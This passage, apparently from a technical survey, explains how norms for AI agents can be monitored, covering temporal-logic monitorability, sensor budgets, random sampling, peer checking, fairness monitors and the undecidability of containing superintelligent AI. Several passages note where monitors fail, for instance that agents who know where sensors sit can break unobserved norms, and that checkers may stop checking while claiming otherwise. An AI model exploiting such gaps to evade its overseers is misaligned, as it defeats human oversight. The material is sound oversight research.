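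The standard example is the norm that every request is eventually answered. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) prove in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* that no finite record settles whether an agent has kept it. Any record could be followed by endless unanswered requests, which would break the norm, or by nothing but answers, which would satisfy it. The monitor can therefore never give either verdict, even though it has a complete record of what has happened so far.

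Adding a deadline changes this. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) compares the norm with a version that requires a response within five time units. If five units pass without a response, nothing that happens later can repair the breach. Every violation contains such a moment, so the new norm is a safety norm. It is not a co-safety norm, because another request may always arrive and go unanswered. The classification does not depend on the deadline's length. A fifty-year limit also produces a safety norm, although it would be too long to be of much use in a hospital.

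Amara and colleagues generalise the example to metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to LTL. The logic builds its other time operators from "until". "Eventually answered" means that anything may happen until there is an answer, and "always" means "not eventually not". Their test counts the negations around each "until" that has no time limit. A monitor can detect every violation if all the counts are odd, and every case of compliance if all are even. In the request norm, "always" contributes an odd count and "eventually" an even one, so the formula passes neither half of the test. Putting a limit of five time units on "eventually" removes the even count and leaves only the odd one, so the formula passes the test for violations.

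When a monitor cannot reach a definite verdict, an overseer may still want a provisional one. Amjad and colleagues describe a variant of LTL that adds the verdicts "presumably kept" and "presumably broken", based on treating the record so far as complete. An unanswered request makes the norm presumably broken, and an answer changes the verdict to presumably kept. Such a monitor could produce a useful list of unanswered letters to follow up, but its provisional verdicts would be a poor basis for penalties because they may be wrong.

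The difficulty also disappears if the agent's work has a definite end. If the hospital shuts the agent down on 31 December and closes the record, any request still unanswered then is a violation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how intrusion-detection systems reason about time, notes that a version of LTL for finite traces suits logs. Using it on a log that is still growing is riskier, because the last entry in the file is only the latest so far.

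### The dispute over "monitorable"

Bollig's definition of monitorability is one of several. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) found no generally accepted definition and reported serious errors in frequently cited ones. Its opening example is the requirement that failure never occurs and success eventually does, which some definitions count as monitorable and others do not.

The requirement can defensibly be called monitorable or unmonitorable, depending on whether a monitor has to detect every violation or only some. A failure proves a violation, and a failure always remains possible, so a definite verdict does too. But a system that runs forever with neither failure nor success also violates the requirement, and no finite record can prove that violation.

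The 2019 paper therefore grades monitors by what they guarantee. The speed camera met the standard of reaching a verdict on at least one execution. A stronger requirement, which the monitor in the example satisfies, is that a verdict must remain possible at every point. A still stronger requirement is that the monitor detect every violation, or every case of compliance. The strongest monitors do both. For oversight, detecting every violation is usually what matters, and a norm can be "monitorable" in Bollig's sense without that guarantee.

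Amjad and colleagues, who call the meaning of "monitorable" a "murky question", arranged the competing definitions in a hierarchy. Every class in this list is strictly larger than the next:

- norms for which at least one finite record yields a definite verdict;
- norms for which a definite verdict remains reachable after every record, which is Bollig's definition;
- finite combinations of safety and co-safety norms, using "and" and "or";
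- safety norms alone, or co-safety norms alone;
- norms that are both, so that every behaviour eventually receives a definite verdict.

The gap between Bollig's class and the combinations shows how easily a norm can qualify as monitorable. "Compare prices again and again, without end" is not monitorable, but adding "or obtain a waiver at some point" makes it so, because a waiver would prove compliance and always remains possible. The monitor still cannot detect that an agent has stopped comparing prices. Bauer recounts that Falcone and colleagues at first equated the monitorable properties with the combinations and later corrected the mistake. Given this history, Amjad and colleagues took a sensible precaution by checking all their proofs in Isabelle, a program that verifies each step of a proof.

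They also prove that combining monitorable norms, in Bollig's sense, with "and", "or" and "not" gives another monitorable norm, so a finite rulebook of such norms is monitorable as a whole. This does not hold for the largest class in the list, where two norms that each allow some verdict can allow none when combined.

The 2026 and 2019 hierarchies look similar but rest on different assumptions about whether a system may stop. Amjad and colleagues assume that another state always follows, so a monitor can settle the rule against ordering tomorrow once tomorrow comes. The 2019 paper also allows behaviours that end, and in that case only trivial norms have a monitor that detects every violation and every case of compliance. If an agent complies by stopping before it does anything, the monitor must accept the empty record and, since verdicts are permanent, everything that could follow. If stopping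 there violates the norm, the monitor must reject everything. An overseer whose agent might be offline tomorrow should specify in the norm how to treat that case.

### Adding data and clock times

LTL cannot easily express the rule that the agent must pay the right supplier the right amount within thirty days. Metric temporal logic can express the thirty-day deadline. *Metric first-order temporal logic* also has variables for data, such as order numbers, suppliers and amounts, and the quantifiers "for every" and "there exists". A record in this logic is a series of timestamped tables, each listing the facts that hold at one moment.

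*Maris* (2025), a system for enforcing privacy policies on groups of AI agents, writes the logic in a readable notation. One of its sample policies forbids sending patient information to an unauthorised agent. In similar notation, the hospital could write a rule about payments:

`FORALL n. FORALL s. FORALL a. pay(n, s, a) IMPLIES ONCE[0, 2592000] order(n, s, a)`

Whenever the agent pays a supplier for an order, it must have placed that order with the same supplier, for the same amount, within the previous thirty days (2,592,000 seconds).

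A program checks such a rule by looking for counterexamples. In the report version of a 2008 paper, Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues describe a monitor that evaluates the negation of the rule at every time point and discards data it no longer needs. Here it would look for a payment without a matching order in the past thirty days. If the agent orders gloves for 900 euros on 1 March and pays 950 euros on 15 March, the monitor can report the payment because the amounts do not match. The order number also prevents one payment from seeming to discharge two orders, as happened with a single flag.

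This extra precision requires more memory, because the monitor has to store every order that a later payment might match, not just whether one exists. *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) proves that, under certain restrictions, the memory grows at most polynomially with the amount of data in the record. Its method allows any nesting of past operators and time-limited future operators.

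A rule is often easier to monitor if it refers to the past. Bollig points out that a monitor can summarise the relevant past with a finite number of clock values, whereas a formula about the future may create several obligations that the monitor has to track at once. A program can check "Pay only for orders from the last thirty days" by looking back from each payment. "Pay every order within thirty days" refers to the future, but a program can still check it by looking back thirty days after each order to see whether there was a payment. The two rules are not equivalent, so the choice between them should depend on what the hospital wants to require.

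*The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) presents a program that checks records against formulas in this logic. *SoK* adds that MonPoly can also aggregate data, so it could check a limit on the total paid to one supplier in a month. The survey lists two other monitors: VeriMon, which its developers have formally verified to be correct, and DejaVu, which handles formulas about the past.

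These tools accept only certain fragments of the logic. No program can decide for every formula whether any record could satisfy it, so a hospital may be able to check its records against a rulebook but unable to rule out contradictions among the rules. The standard logic also lacks recursive definitions, which would be needed for a rule about every file derived from a confidential one through any number of copies. An extension of VeriMon allows some recursion, but *SoK* describes it as an open question whether realistic attack patterns require recursive rules and whether monitors have the computing resources to check them.

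Other researchers have used the logic beyond software security. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) applies a version with finite records to business processes. *Early Verification of Legal Compliance via Bounded Satisfiability Checking* (2022) applies the logic to legal requirements, including rules on data collection and use.

### What a system can promise about these norms

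If a program can check a safety norm directly from the record, the operator of an oversight system can promise to detect every violation once the record proves it, and never to accuse an agent that complied. Anyone with the same record and formula can repeat the check and should get the same verdict, which makes disputes easier to settle than when the verdict depends on judgement.

While the agent is still working, the operator can promise only that the agent has committed no violation so far. This promise does not cover prevention, because a monitor may be able to detect a violation that it cannot block. In the gloves example, the program reports the missing payment on 30 April, even if the agent decided three weeks earlier not to pay.

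A program can check these norms reliably only if the record is complete. If a quote is missing from the log, or a payment message is still in transit when the books close, the monitor will wrongly report a violation by an agent that complied. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) presents a monitoring method for systems in which messages arrive late or get lost. Numbering the entries lets the program detect a gap and withhold its verdict until the missing entry arrives. The monitor also needs its own clock or regular entries from the system. Otherwise, if an agent misses a deadline and then does nothing, no event will prompt the monitor to report the violation.

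The operator also has to translate the norm faithfully into a formula. VeriMon's verification shows that the program evaluates formulas correctly, but not that a formula matches what the hospital meant. Specialists make mistakes here too, and Amara and colleagues report that the syntax they gave for metric temporal logic in an earlier paper was incomplete and could not express the negation of "until".

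A small change to a formula can affect which verdicts a monitor can reach. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a developer wants a component that has registered at the start to receive a notification before it unregisters, but adds an "always" to the formula by mistake. A monitor can still prove the resulting norm broken, but can no longer prove it kept. Monic's classification would therefore alert a developer who expected both verdicts.

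A tool that classifies norms by the verdicts they allow would not catch every mistake. Under the rule that the agent must pay before the books close, an order placed on the afternoon of 31 March becomes a violation that evening if it is still unpaid. The hospital may have meant to allow at least a few days for payment, but the rule with that allowance is also a safety norm, so the tool would classify both versions the same way. To find the mistake, somebody has to run the program on an order from the last day of the month and ask the finance office whether it intended that verdict.

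## Norms that need added records, sensors, time or sampling

The hospital's program can check the rules on quotes and deliveries only if the hospital adds new tools. An index of quotes would reorganize information the hospital already has, so the check would take less work but reach the same verdicts. A scanner at the loading dock would add information, so it could settle cases that are undetermined today.

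### Indexes, alarms and clocks

Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues propose several such additions for the platforms on which agents meet. One is a list of bids, or a yes-or-no marker, that shows whether a buyer has bid before leaving the auction house. When a buyer who never bid tries to leave after a day of 200 rounds with 50 bids each, either one saves the program from reading 10,000 log entries. The marker takes less space, but the program could also use the list to check a rule added later, such as a minimum of three bids.

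Checking every action of every agent would soon overload the enforcer, so the paper suggests an *action alarm*. The enforcer registers the actions it needs to check, and the platform alerts it when an agent is about to perform one of them, is performing it or has finished. The alarm itself does no checking. In the auction house, the enforcer would register "leave". When a buyer heads for the exit, the alarm goes off, and the enforcer reads the marker and decides whether leaving would violate the norm.

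An alarm works only for actions that the institution has defined and can monitor. In the police register, users enter data about suspects through a special form, so the designer can put the alarm in the form and have the enforcer check that the user also entered the source. Data that a technician wrote directly to the database would not trigger the alarm.

Deadlines need a different mechanism because an alarm reacts to actions, and an agent can miss a deadline by doing nothing. Testing 1,000 open deadlines every second takes 86.4 million tests a day. With a *clock trigger*, the platform instead sends one signal when each deadline passes, and the enforcer then checks once whether the agent has done its duty.

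The hospital has to install such mechanisms before the conduct it wants to check takes place. A marker that starts at noon does not cover the morning's bids unless someone goes through the old logs once to set it correctly.

### Choosing sensors on a budget

Sensors are often too expensive to install everywhere. Criado (2018), in *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems*, argues that designers cannot always weaken norms to fit the available sensors, because some norms, such as those in laws and contracts, are not theirs to change. Her monitor keeps the norms unchanged and chooses which sensors to buy with a fixed budget, given what each sensor costs and which actions and facts it reveals.

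Her example is a smart home with three norms. Two forbid raising or lowering the thermostat and are always active. The third forbids opening the window while the air conditioner is on. A sensor on the air conditioner costs 5 and detects when somebody switches it on or off or changes the temperature. A sensor on the window costs 1 and detects when somebody opens or closes it. The budget is 5, so the home can have either sensor but not both.

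To compare the options, Criado splits each norm into its parts: the regulated action, the conditions that activate the norm and the conditions that end it. The value of a set of sensors is the sum, over all norms, of the share of parts that the sensors reveal:

`value = Σ over norms (parts revealed / all parts)`

Each thermostat norm has one part because it has no conditions. The window norm has three parts: opening the window, the air conditioner being on, and the air conditioner being off, which ends the prohibition. The air-conditioner sensor detects both thermostat actions and two parts of the window norm, so its value is 1 + 1 + 2/3 = 8/3. The window sensor detects one of the window norm's three parts, so its value is 1/3.

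| Sensors | Cost | Value | Raising the thermostat | Lowering the thermostat | Opening the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window only | 1 | 1/3 | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Air conditioner only | 5 | 8/3 | Decided | Decided | Undetermined |
| Both | 6 | 9/3 | Decided | Decided | Decided |

Suppose somebody switches on the air conditioner, raises the temperature and then opens the window, committing two violations. With only the window sensor, the monitor detects the open window but can't determine whether the air conditioner is on, so it reports neither violation. With only the air-conditioner sensor, it reports the temperature change but misses the open window. Raising the budget from 5 to 6 would pay for the cheap window sensor as well, completing the set of sensors.

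The formula gives the air-conditioner sensor credit for two thirds of the window norm, even though the monitor cannot detect any violation of that norm without observing the window. This partial credit can be misleading because a sensor that reveals the conditions of three norms, but none of the regulated actions, could score 2 without detecting any violations, while a sensor that fully covers one norm scores 1.

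Criado accepts this imprecision because it makes choosing sensors manageable. With 50 sensors there are about 1.1 quadrillion possible sets, and finding the best affordable one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Her formula has diminishing returns, meaning that a sensor never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set contained in it. A formula that counted only fully covered norms would lack this property, because the window sensor would add nothing by itself but would add a whole norm once the other sensor was in place.

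A simple "greedy" method builds one set of sensors by repeatedly adding the affordable sensor that contributes the most value, and another by adding the one that contributes the most value for its cost. It then keeps the better set. If returns diminish as sensors are added, this set is guaranteed to have at least ½(1 − 1/e), or about 32 per cent, of the highest value that the budget allows, and it usually has much more. In the smart home, both searches choose the air-conditioner sensor.

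Criado tested the method in randomly generated environments, with 1,000 runs per experiment. In the larger environments, 100 agents acted at random under random norms, and the monitor had 10 to 50 sensors to choose from. The smaller ones had five agents and at most ten sensors, so she could try every set of sensors within the budget and find the best. She compared her monitor with a simple one that buys the cheapest sensors until the budget runs out, and with a "dynamic" one that predicts the agents' next actions and switches sensors at every step.

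When she varied the budget, her monitor detected on average 7 to 16 per cent more violations and fulfilments than the simple monitor. It detected 1 to 4 per cent fewer than the dynamic one, which was not a statistically significant difference, and it needed 71 to 94 per cent less time. In the small environments it found 89 per cent of what the best set found. She also calculated how many norms her monitor could check in the larger environments:

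| Budget as a share of the cost of all sensors | Norms it can always decide | Norms it can sometimes decide | Norms it cannot decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 14% | 56% |
| 40% | 52% | 19% | 29% |
| 60% | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| 80% | 79% | 15% | 6% |
| 100% | 89% | 11% | 0% |

The first fifth of the money makes 44 per cent of the norms at least partly verifiable, and the last fifth adds only 6 per cent.

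The dynamic monitor did much worse in four standard planning problems, where a single agent pursued a goal. Criado's monitor detected 17 to 114 per cent more. This is partly because a monitor that keeps switching sensors has gaps in its record of every action. It can still detect a forbidden act, but it cannot establish that an agent failed to meet an obligation, since the agent may have met it while the monitor was using other sensors.

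None of the simulated agents knew where the sensors were or tried to avoid them. In a real home, people who learn that only the air conditioner has a sensor can open the window undetected. A fixed set of sensors guarantees that the monitor can check certain norms, but agents who know where the sensors are can work out which other norms they can break safely.

An appendix deals with unreliable sensors by multiplying the value of a set of sensors by the probability that all of them work. This can penalise unreliable sensors too heavily. If the budget were 6 and the window sensor failed 20 per cent of the time, both sensors together would score 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, less than the 2.67 of the air-conditioner sensor alone. The window sensor would therefore be left out, even though it would usually show whether the third norm was followed. Some caution is still sensible, because Criado's monitor treats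 an action as not having happened if its sensor reported nothing, so a broken sensor can lead to a false verdict of "complied with".

### Checking later, or checking a sample

Some checks take a lot of work even when all the records exist. For example, a clerk at the hospital may have to spend half an hour on the correspondence behind each order to confirm that three quotes were genuine. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues suggest doing such checks when the system has spare capacity, on a schedule or at random.

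Scheduled checks delay detection. If a check runs daily at midnight, a violation at 1 a.m. goes unnoticed for 23 hours, by which time the money may be gone. Running checks only when the system has spare capacity interferes less with other work, but a system that is always busy may never run them. In either case, the agent must not be able to alter the record before the check runs.

If the hospital can't afford to check every order even at night, it can check a random sample. Let p be the probability that it checks any given act, and n the number of violations the agent commits. If the choices are independent and a check always reveals a violation, the probability of catching at least one is:

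`P(at least one caught) = 1 − (1 − p)^n`

If the hospital samples 5 per cent of acts, it has about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^20) of catching at least one of an agent's 20 violations.

| Violations committed | Probability of catching at least one, with 5% of acts sampled |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 45 | 90% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

Sampling is therefore likely to expose a habit but miss a single act. It suits a rule against small overpayments, which do serious damage only when they add up. If one violation could ruin the hospital, a 95 per cent chance of missing it is unacceptable.

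The hospital could check every act by one agent in twenty, instead of one act in twenty across all agents. For an agent that commits 20 violations, there would then be a 5 per cent chance that the hospital discovers all of them and a 95 per cent chance that it discovers none. Both schemes would detect an average of one of that agent's violations, but sampling acts is much better at finding out which agents misbehave.

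For a norm that connects several events, the sample has to consist of whole cases. If the hospital kept a random 5 per cent of log entries, it would retain an order and all three of its quotes only once in 160,000 orders. It should instead draw orders at random and then look up every quote for each one.

A sample without violations also gives information about the rest. If the true violation rate is r, the probability that 300 random checks find nothing is (1 − r)^300. This falls to 5 per cent when r is about 1 per cent:

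`(1 − r)^300 = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01`

The hospital can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. This means that if the rate were 1 per cent or more, a sample of this size would be clean at most about one time in twenty. The upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean checks, so a bound of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 clean checks.

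An agent that makes 100,000 payments a year could commit nearly 1,000 violations and still be within the bound. If the clerks recognise only 80 per cent of the violations they examine, the bound rises to about 1.2 per cent. The bound also applies only to the period the sample came from, so the sample is poor evidence about how the agent behaves after a software update.

### When fines deter

An overseer can use a small sample to influence the acts it never checks, if the agent fears being caught. Suppose that an agent gains g from a violation and keeps the gain even if it is caught. With a detection probability p and a fine F, the violation does not pay if:

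`p × F > g`

If breaking the rule gains someone 100 euros and the hospital checks 5 per cent of acts, the fine has to exceed 2,000 euros to deter violations. If the law caps fines at 500 euros, the hospital has to check more than 20 per cent of acts. In theory, very rare checks with enormous fines work as well as frequent checks with moderate fines, and they cost less.

This reasoning assumes that the offender knows p and F, compares them with the gain and can pay. People respond to their perceived chance of being caught, which may be very different from the true chance. Raising a fine above the value of everything a company owns adds no deterrence. Fines prevent honest mistakes only by making people more careful.

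Agents must also be unable to predict which acts the monitor will check, because an agent that knew its act would go unchecked could break the norm without risk. In *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016), the system therefore decides whether to check a post only after an agent has submitted it.

The formula is harder to apply to AI agents. The hospital's purchasing agent has no money of its own, so any fine falls on the company that operates it. The company may respond by retraining or restricting the agent, and then the formula describes the company's incentives. The agent's behaviour changes only if somebody changes the agent or if it takes the penalty into account in its decisions. An agent that pays twice because it misreads invoices will keep misreading them whatever the fine is.

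Sampling is still useful for agents that fines do not affect, because it measures how often they break the rules and reveals faults to repair. If the operator runs many copies of the same agent, one detected violation may be especially informative, since all the copies may have the same fault.

### Agents that check one another

Fines also fail if an agent can leave the system and come back under another name. In 2016, Alechina and colleagues designed a system that works without fines by having the agents do the checking themselves. In their example, agents post content on a website, and a norm forbids posts that are abusive or infringe copyright. Checking a post takes effort, so agents need a reason to do it.

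Agents volunteer to check posts because they can earn tokens, a virtual currency they need in order to post. An agent pays one token per post, and a checker earns tokens only for finding a violation. If a fraction b of posts break the norm, the reward is 1/b tokens, so a checker earns one token per check on average. For example, if one post in five breaks the norm, finding a violation earns five tokens. An agent volunteers whenever its supply of tokens falls below a certain level.

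The number of tokens in circulation has to stay constant. Nobody needs to volunteer when there are too many, and agents can't afford to post when there are too few. The posting agent therefore gives its token to another agent chosen at random, and a randomly chosen agent with enough tokens pays the finder's reward. Newcomers start with no tokens, so an agent gains none by leaving and rejoining under a new name.

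How well this works depends on whether violations are accidental or deliberate. In the accidental case, agents don't know that a post breaks the norm and gain nothing from the violation. The paper proves that a large system of patient agents then has an equilibrium in which volunteers check every post and catch every violation. In this equilibrium, no agent can gain more than a negligible amount by changing its behaviour.

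If violations are deliberate, perfect enforcement cannot be an equilibrium. If checkers caught every bad post, nobody would submit one, so checkers would never earn a reward and would stop checking, perhaps while still claiming to do it. Submitting bad posts would then become worthwhile again.

The designer can nevertheless make violations as rare as he likes. Suppose a good post is worth 1 to the agent that submits it and a bad post is worth κ, where κ is greater than 1. The system discards any bad post that a volunteer finds, so its author gets nothing. If volunteers check each post with probability 1 − 1/κ, a bad post is worth κ × 1/κ = 1 on average, the same as a good one. Half of all posts need checking if a bad post is worth twice as much as a good one, and 90 per cent if it is worth ten times as much. Without fines, the system therefore needs many checks, whereas a large enough fine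 would deter the same violation with a much smaller sample.

Agents that gain equally from good and bad posts might submit any mixture, so the system adjusts how often it checks to move them towards a target rate of bad posts. If κ is 2, the target is 1 per cent and the observed rate is 2 per cent, the system has volunteers check 75 per cent of posts instead of 50. If the observed rate drops to 0.5 per cent, it stops checking until violations become more common. The system therefore needs a few violations to keep the checkers working, which the paper admits is perverse. At the target rate, volunteers catch half of the bad posts, so about one post in 200 breaches the norm and still appears on the website.

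In simulations with 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens quickly settled close to the theoretical prediction and stayed there. With 100 agents it fluctuated about ten times as much, which may be tolerable, according to the paper. All the simulated agents followed the prescribed rule for volunteering, so the simulations tested the stability of the currency, not whether real agents would follow the rule. A single malicious agent could halt the basic version by lying about how many tokens others hold.

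The method covers only norms that forbid a single act or the state that results from it. A volunteer can tell whether a post is abusive by reading it, but would need to see more than one event to tell whether a buyer left an auction without bidding. The paper leaves conditional norms and multi-step procedures to future work. It also assumes that a checker can judge a post objectively and supply evidence that others can verify in almost no time, so paying volunteers will not help with norms that people interpret differently.

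### Limits on rates

The hospital can count late payments and enforce a rule that no more than 2 per cent may be late in any year. But a rule that the agent must be equally likely to accept bids from new and established suppliers concerns the agent's tendencies. A fair agent could produce a lopsided run of decisions by chance, so no record of decisions strictly proves a violation. A program can still estimate the tendency, and more decisions make the estimate more precise.

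Suppose the hospital tolerates a difference of 10 percentage points. The agent has accepted 60 of 100 bids from established suppliers and 45 of 100 from new ones. The observed difference is 15 points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 29 points, so the verdict is undetermined. If the same percentages held for 1,000 bids of each kind, the interval would run from about 11 to 19 points, and the hospital could report a violation with a small, known risk of being wrong.

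Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, build monitors that update such an interval after every decision. They point out that ordinary runtime monitors, which move between a finite number of internal states, cannot check statistical properties. Their monitors also need counters, but each update took less than a millisecond in experiments on bank loans and college admissions. The guarantees assume that the decision-maker's underlying probabilities stay the same while the monitor gathers data.

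Henzinger and colleagues distinguish two guarantees. A *pointwise sound* monitor gives an interval that is correct with, say, 95 per cent probability at any one moment. A *uniformly sound* monitor gives wider intervals, which have a 95 per cent probability of all being correct at every moment, including future ones. The difference matters if the hospital raises an alarm the first time an interval lies beyond the limit. With 20 independent pointwise checks, the probability that at least one interval is wrong would be 64 per cent, by the same arithmetic as for sampling. Successive intervals share data, so the real probability is lower, but a hospital that checks every day should use a uniformly sound monitor.

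An overseer checking whether bank loans are fair also has to choose what to compare. *Demographic parity* requires two groups to have nearly the same probability of getting a loan. *Equal opportunity* requires this only among people who would repay. Equal opportunity may be fairer to the bank, but it is harder to check because the bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

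Missing outcomes can also delay a verdict. In *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025) replayed data from Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014 on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants in American courts will reoffend. Their monitor checked whether the rates at which the tool wrongly and rightly rated defendants as high-risk differed by more than 0.1 between black and white defendants. COMPAS predicts two years ahead, so the monitor could not count a high-risk rating as wrong until two years had passed without a new offence. It established unfairness less than a month after the first outcomes were available.

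Baumeister and colleagues argue that two years without a verdict from the monitor matter little, given how long such tools stay in use. But the delay matters to the defendants assessed during those years. A monitor of demographic parity would not have to wait, since it needs only the ratings, but it would check a different norm.

They also had to stop the monitor from raising alarms about the first few cases. Their estimate starts from a prior guess γ and gives it the weight of κ imaginary cases (this κ has nothing to do with the value of a bad post):

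`estimate = (favourable cases + γ × κ) / (all cases + κ)`

If the monitor starts with a guess of 0.5 and a weight of 24, and a company rejects its first two female applicants, it estimates the company's probability of hiring a woman as 12/26, or 0.46, instead of zero. In a simulated company that hired men with probability 0.5 and women with probability 0.2, the monitor raised constant alarms from about the 85th time point. It raised none for a company that treated men and women equally. The guess and weight need to be chosen carefully. In simulated seminar admissions, a weight of 80 produced 187 times as many alarms about random selection as about an algorithm designed to equalise acceptance rates, while a weight of 30 produced only about six times as many.

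Sometimes a law requires the missing record. The European Union's Digital Services Act obliges large online platforms to file a statement of reasons for every moderation decision, including whether they made it automatically. In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) connected a monitoring tool to the resulting public database and examined the Google Play Store's decisions in December 2025. Throughout the month, software made more than 90 per cent of decisions about Italian or English content. For German content, the share often fell below 80 per cent but approached 100 per cent at weekends.

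The weekend pattern suggests that the availability of human moderators affects how the store treats German content. It doesn't show that automated decisions were worse than human ones. Someone would have to review the decisions to establish that. The database is too large to read in full for every check. Instagram alone files about 5.5 million statements a day, so the tool requests only the relevant ones, which cut the loading time for one Instagram check by 93 per cent.

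### Comparisons between cases

A norm of equal treatment can also protect individuals. Suppose the hospital's agent must treat suppliers alike if they make the same offer. In March it rejects one supplier's gloves at 900 euros, and in April it accepts another's of the same quality at the same price. The two decisions together break the norm, though neither does by itself.

Computer scientists call a requirement of this kind a *hyperproperty* if the cases belong to separate runs of a system, each with its own record. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) explains that a monitor must then consider sets of records rather than judge each one in isolation. According to *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021), the monitor must store the records it has seen and keep checking the growing collection against the norm. With 1,000 past cases there are 499,500 pairs, and with 10,000 there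 are nearly 50 million.

If the norm forbids a certain kind of pair, one such pair proves a violation, but compliance can't be proved while new cases may still arrive. Other norms require every run to have a matching run of a certain kind. Opacity, for example, requires that every run with the secret event have a matching run without it. If the monitor hasn't seen a matching run, the system might still be able to produce one.

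*Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) addresses this difficulty by letting the monitor build some of the records itself. Whoever writes the norm also supplies a function that generates the idealised or alternative run, and the monitor compares it with the run that took place. The monitor can then reach sound verdicts on more norms, including opacity, and can detect some violations faster. The hospital could borrow the idea by giving its agent the same quotes twice, with the suppliers' names swapped the second time. If the agent's choices are partly random, the hospital would have to repeat the test many times and compare how often the agent makes each choice.

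Two offers are rarely identical, so a useful norm has to cover similar ones. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Henzinger, 2025) proposes a monitor that raises an alarm whenever two similar past inputs led to dissimilar outputs. The monitor has to search all earlier cases for those within a fixed distance of the new one, and much of the work goes into making this search fast enough. It can measure distance only after somebody has defined it. For gloves, a definition might combine price, thickness and delivery time, but whoever writes it has to decide how many days of delay count as much as a one-euro difference in price.

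## Norms the record shows but a program cannot decide

A program can compare any two offers of gloves once somebody has decided how many days of delay count as much as a one-euro difference in price. For other norms, nobody can write such a definition in advance. The hospital's order book shows which bed the purchasing agent bought, but a program can't determine from it whether the bed suits the ward, so it needs a nurse's judgment.

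People call such norms undecidable, a word that covers three problems with different remedies. The program may lack a fact it needs, the norm may contain a term that requires judgement, or the question may be one that no algorithm can answer in every case.

| Problem | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Correct the data in a register if they are incorrect | Another source of information |
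| Term that needs judgement | Buy only equipment suited to the ward | A ruling from somebody competent to give one |
| No general algorithm | Install only software that can never send patient data outside the hospital | A proof about the particular program, or limits on what software may do |

### Missing facts and matters of judgement

A program cannot check the duty to correct a register if it lacks the facts needed to tell whether an entry is wrong. Suppose the police register gives a suspect's date of birth as 4 May 1985. If the police connect the program to the civil registry, it can compare the two dates, so this part of the norm becomes verifiable with extra resources. But no registry can confirm that the suspect was at a warehouse on a certain night, so an officer has to question witnesses.

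Extra facts do not settle a question of judgement. Even if the program had the bed's dimensions, its load limit and the medical needs of every patient on the ward, it would still have to weigh a narrow frame against easy cleaning. Two experienced nurses with the same information might disagree. A designer can test whether a norm needs judgement by asking whether competent people who knew all the relevant facts could still reach different answers.

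Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues recommend delegating the decision to a person for all norms in this grade, but that person's task varies. An officer who checks a date of birth is establishing a fact, and a birth certificate may later prove him wrong. When a nurse rules on a bed, she is deciding how to apply a standard, and the best check on her decision may be another nurse's ruling.

### Rice's theorem

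The mathematical sense of "undecidable" concerns programs. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem doesn't cover how a program is written, so an algorithm can easily check whether a program is longer than 1,000 lines.

The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such an algorithm existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction, which would make the prediction wrong.

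Now suppose that a checker could read any purchasing program and always determine whether it would ever place an order above 5,000 euros. Take any other program M, which cannot place orders, and any input x. A programmer could then write a purchasing program with two steps:

1. Run M on x and ignore the result.
2. Order a bed for 6,000 euros.

This program breaks the limit if M stops on x, and otherwise never reaches the second step. The checker's answer would therefore reveal whether M stops, which no algorithm can determine for every M and x. The same construction works for other properties, with the second step replaced by the behaviour of a program that has the property. (If a program that never produces any output already has the property, the second step has to copy a program that lacks it.)

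The hospital can check the order book despite Rice's theorem, because the monitor only has to compare the orders in one finite record with the limit. The checker in the proof has to predict everything a program could ever do. A program can also determine whether another program will break the limit within its first million steps on a given input, by running it for that many steps.

The theorem also does not rule out proofs about particular programs. A purchasing program obeys a limit of 5,000 euros per order if every order must pass through a final step that blocks larger amounts, whatever the rest of the code does. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code meets its specification. They could design the kernel with the proof in mind, whereas a general checker would have to handle any code it received.

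A checker may also return "don't know". The hospital could install only software that a checker has proved safe. By Rice's theorem, a checker that never approves an unsafe program must fail to approve some safe ones. This may be acceptable if enough useful programs pass.

### Does the theorem rule out containing AI?

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied this kind of argument to a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. They argued that an overseer could contain the AI only with an algorithm that determines whether running the AI's program would harm humans. An algorithm that could always do this would solve the halting problem, because it would have to classify programs that run an arbitrary computation and cause harm once the computation finishes. They concluded that total containment is impossible in principle.

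In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned with a given standard. They argue that developers could instead build systems from operations already proved to be aligned, and require that the systems always stop. Stopping is not enough by itself, because a program that always stops may have infinitely many possible inputs, and questions about its behavior on all of them can still be undecidable.

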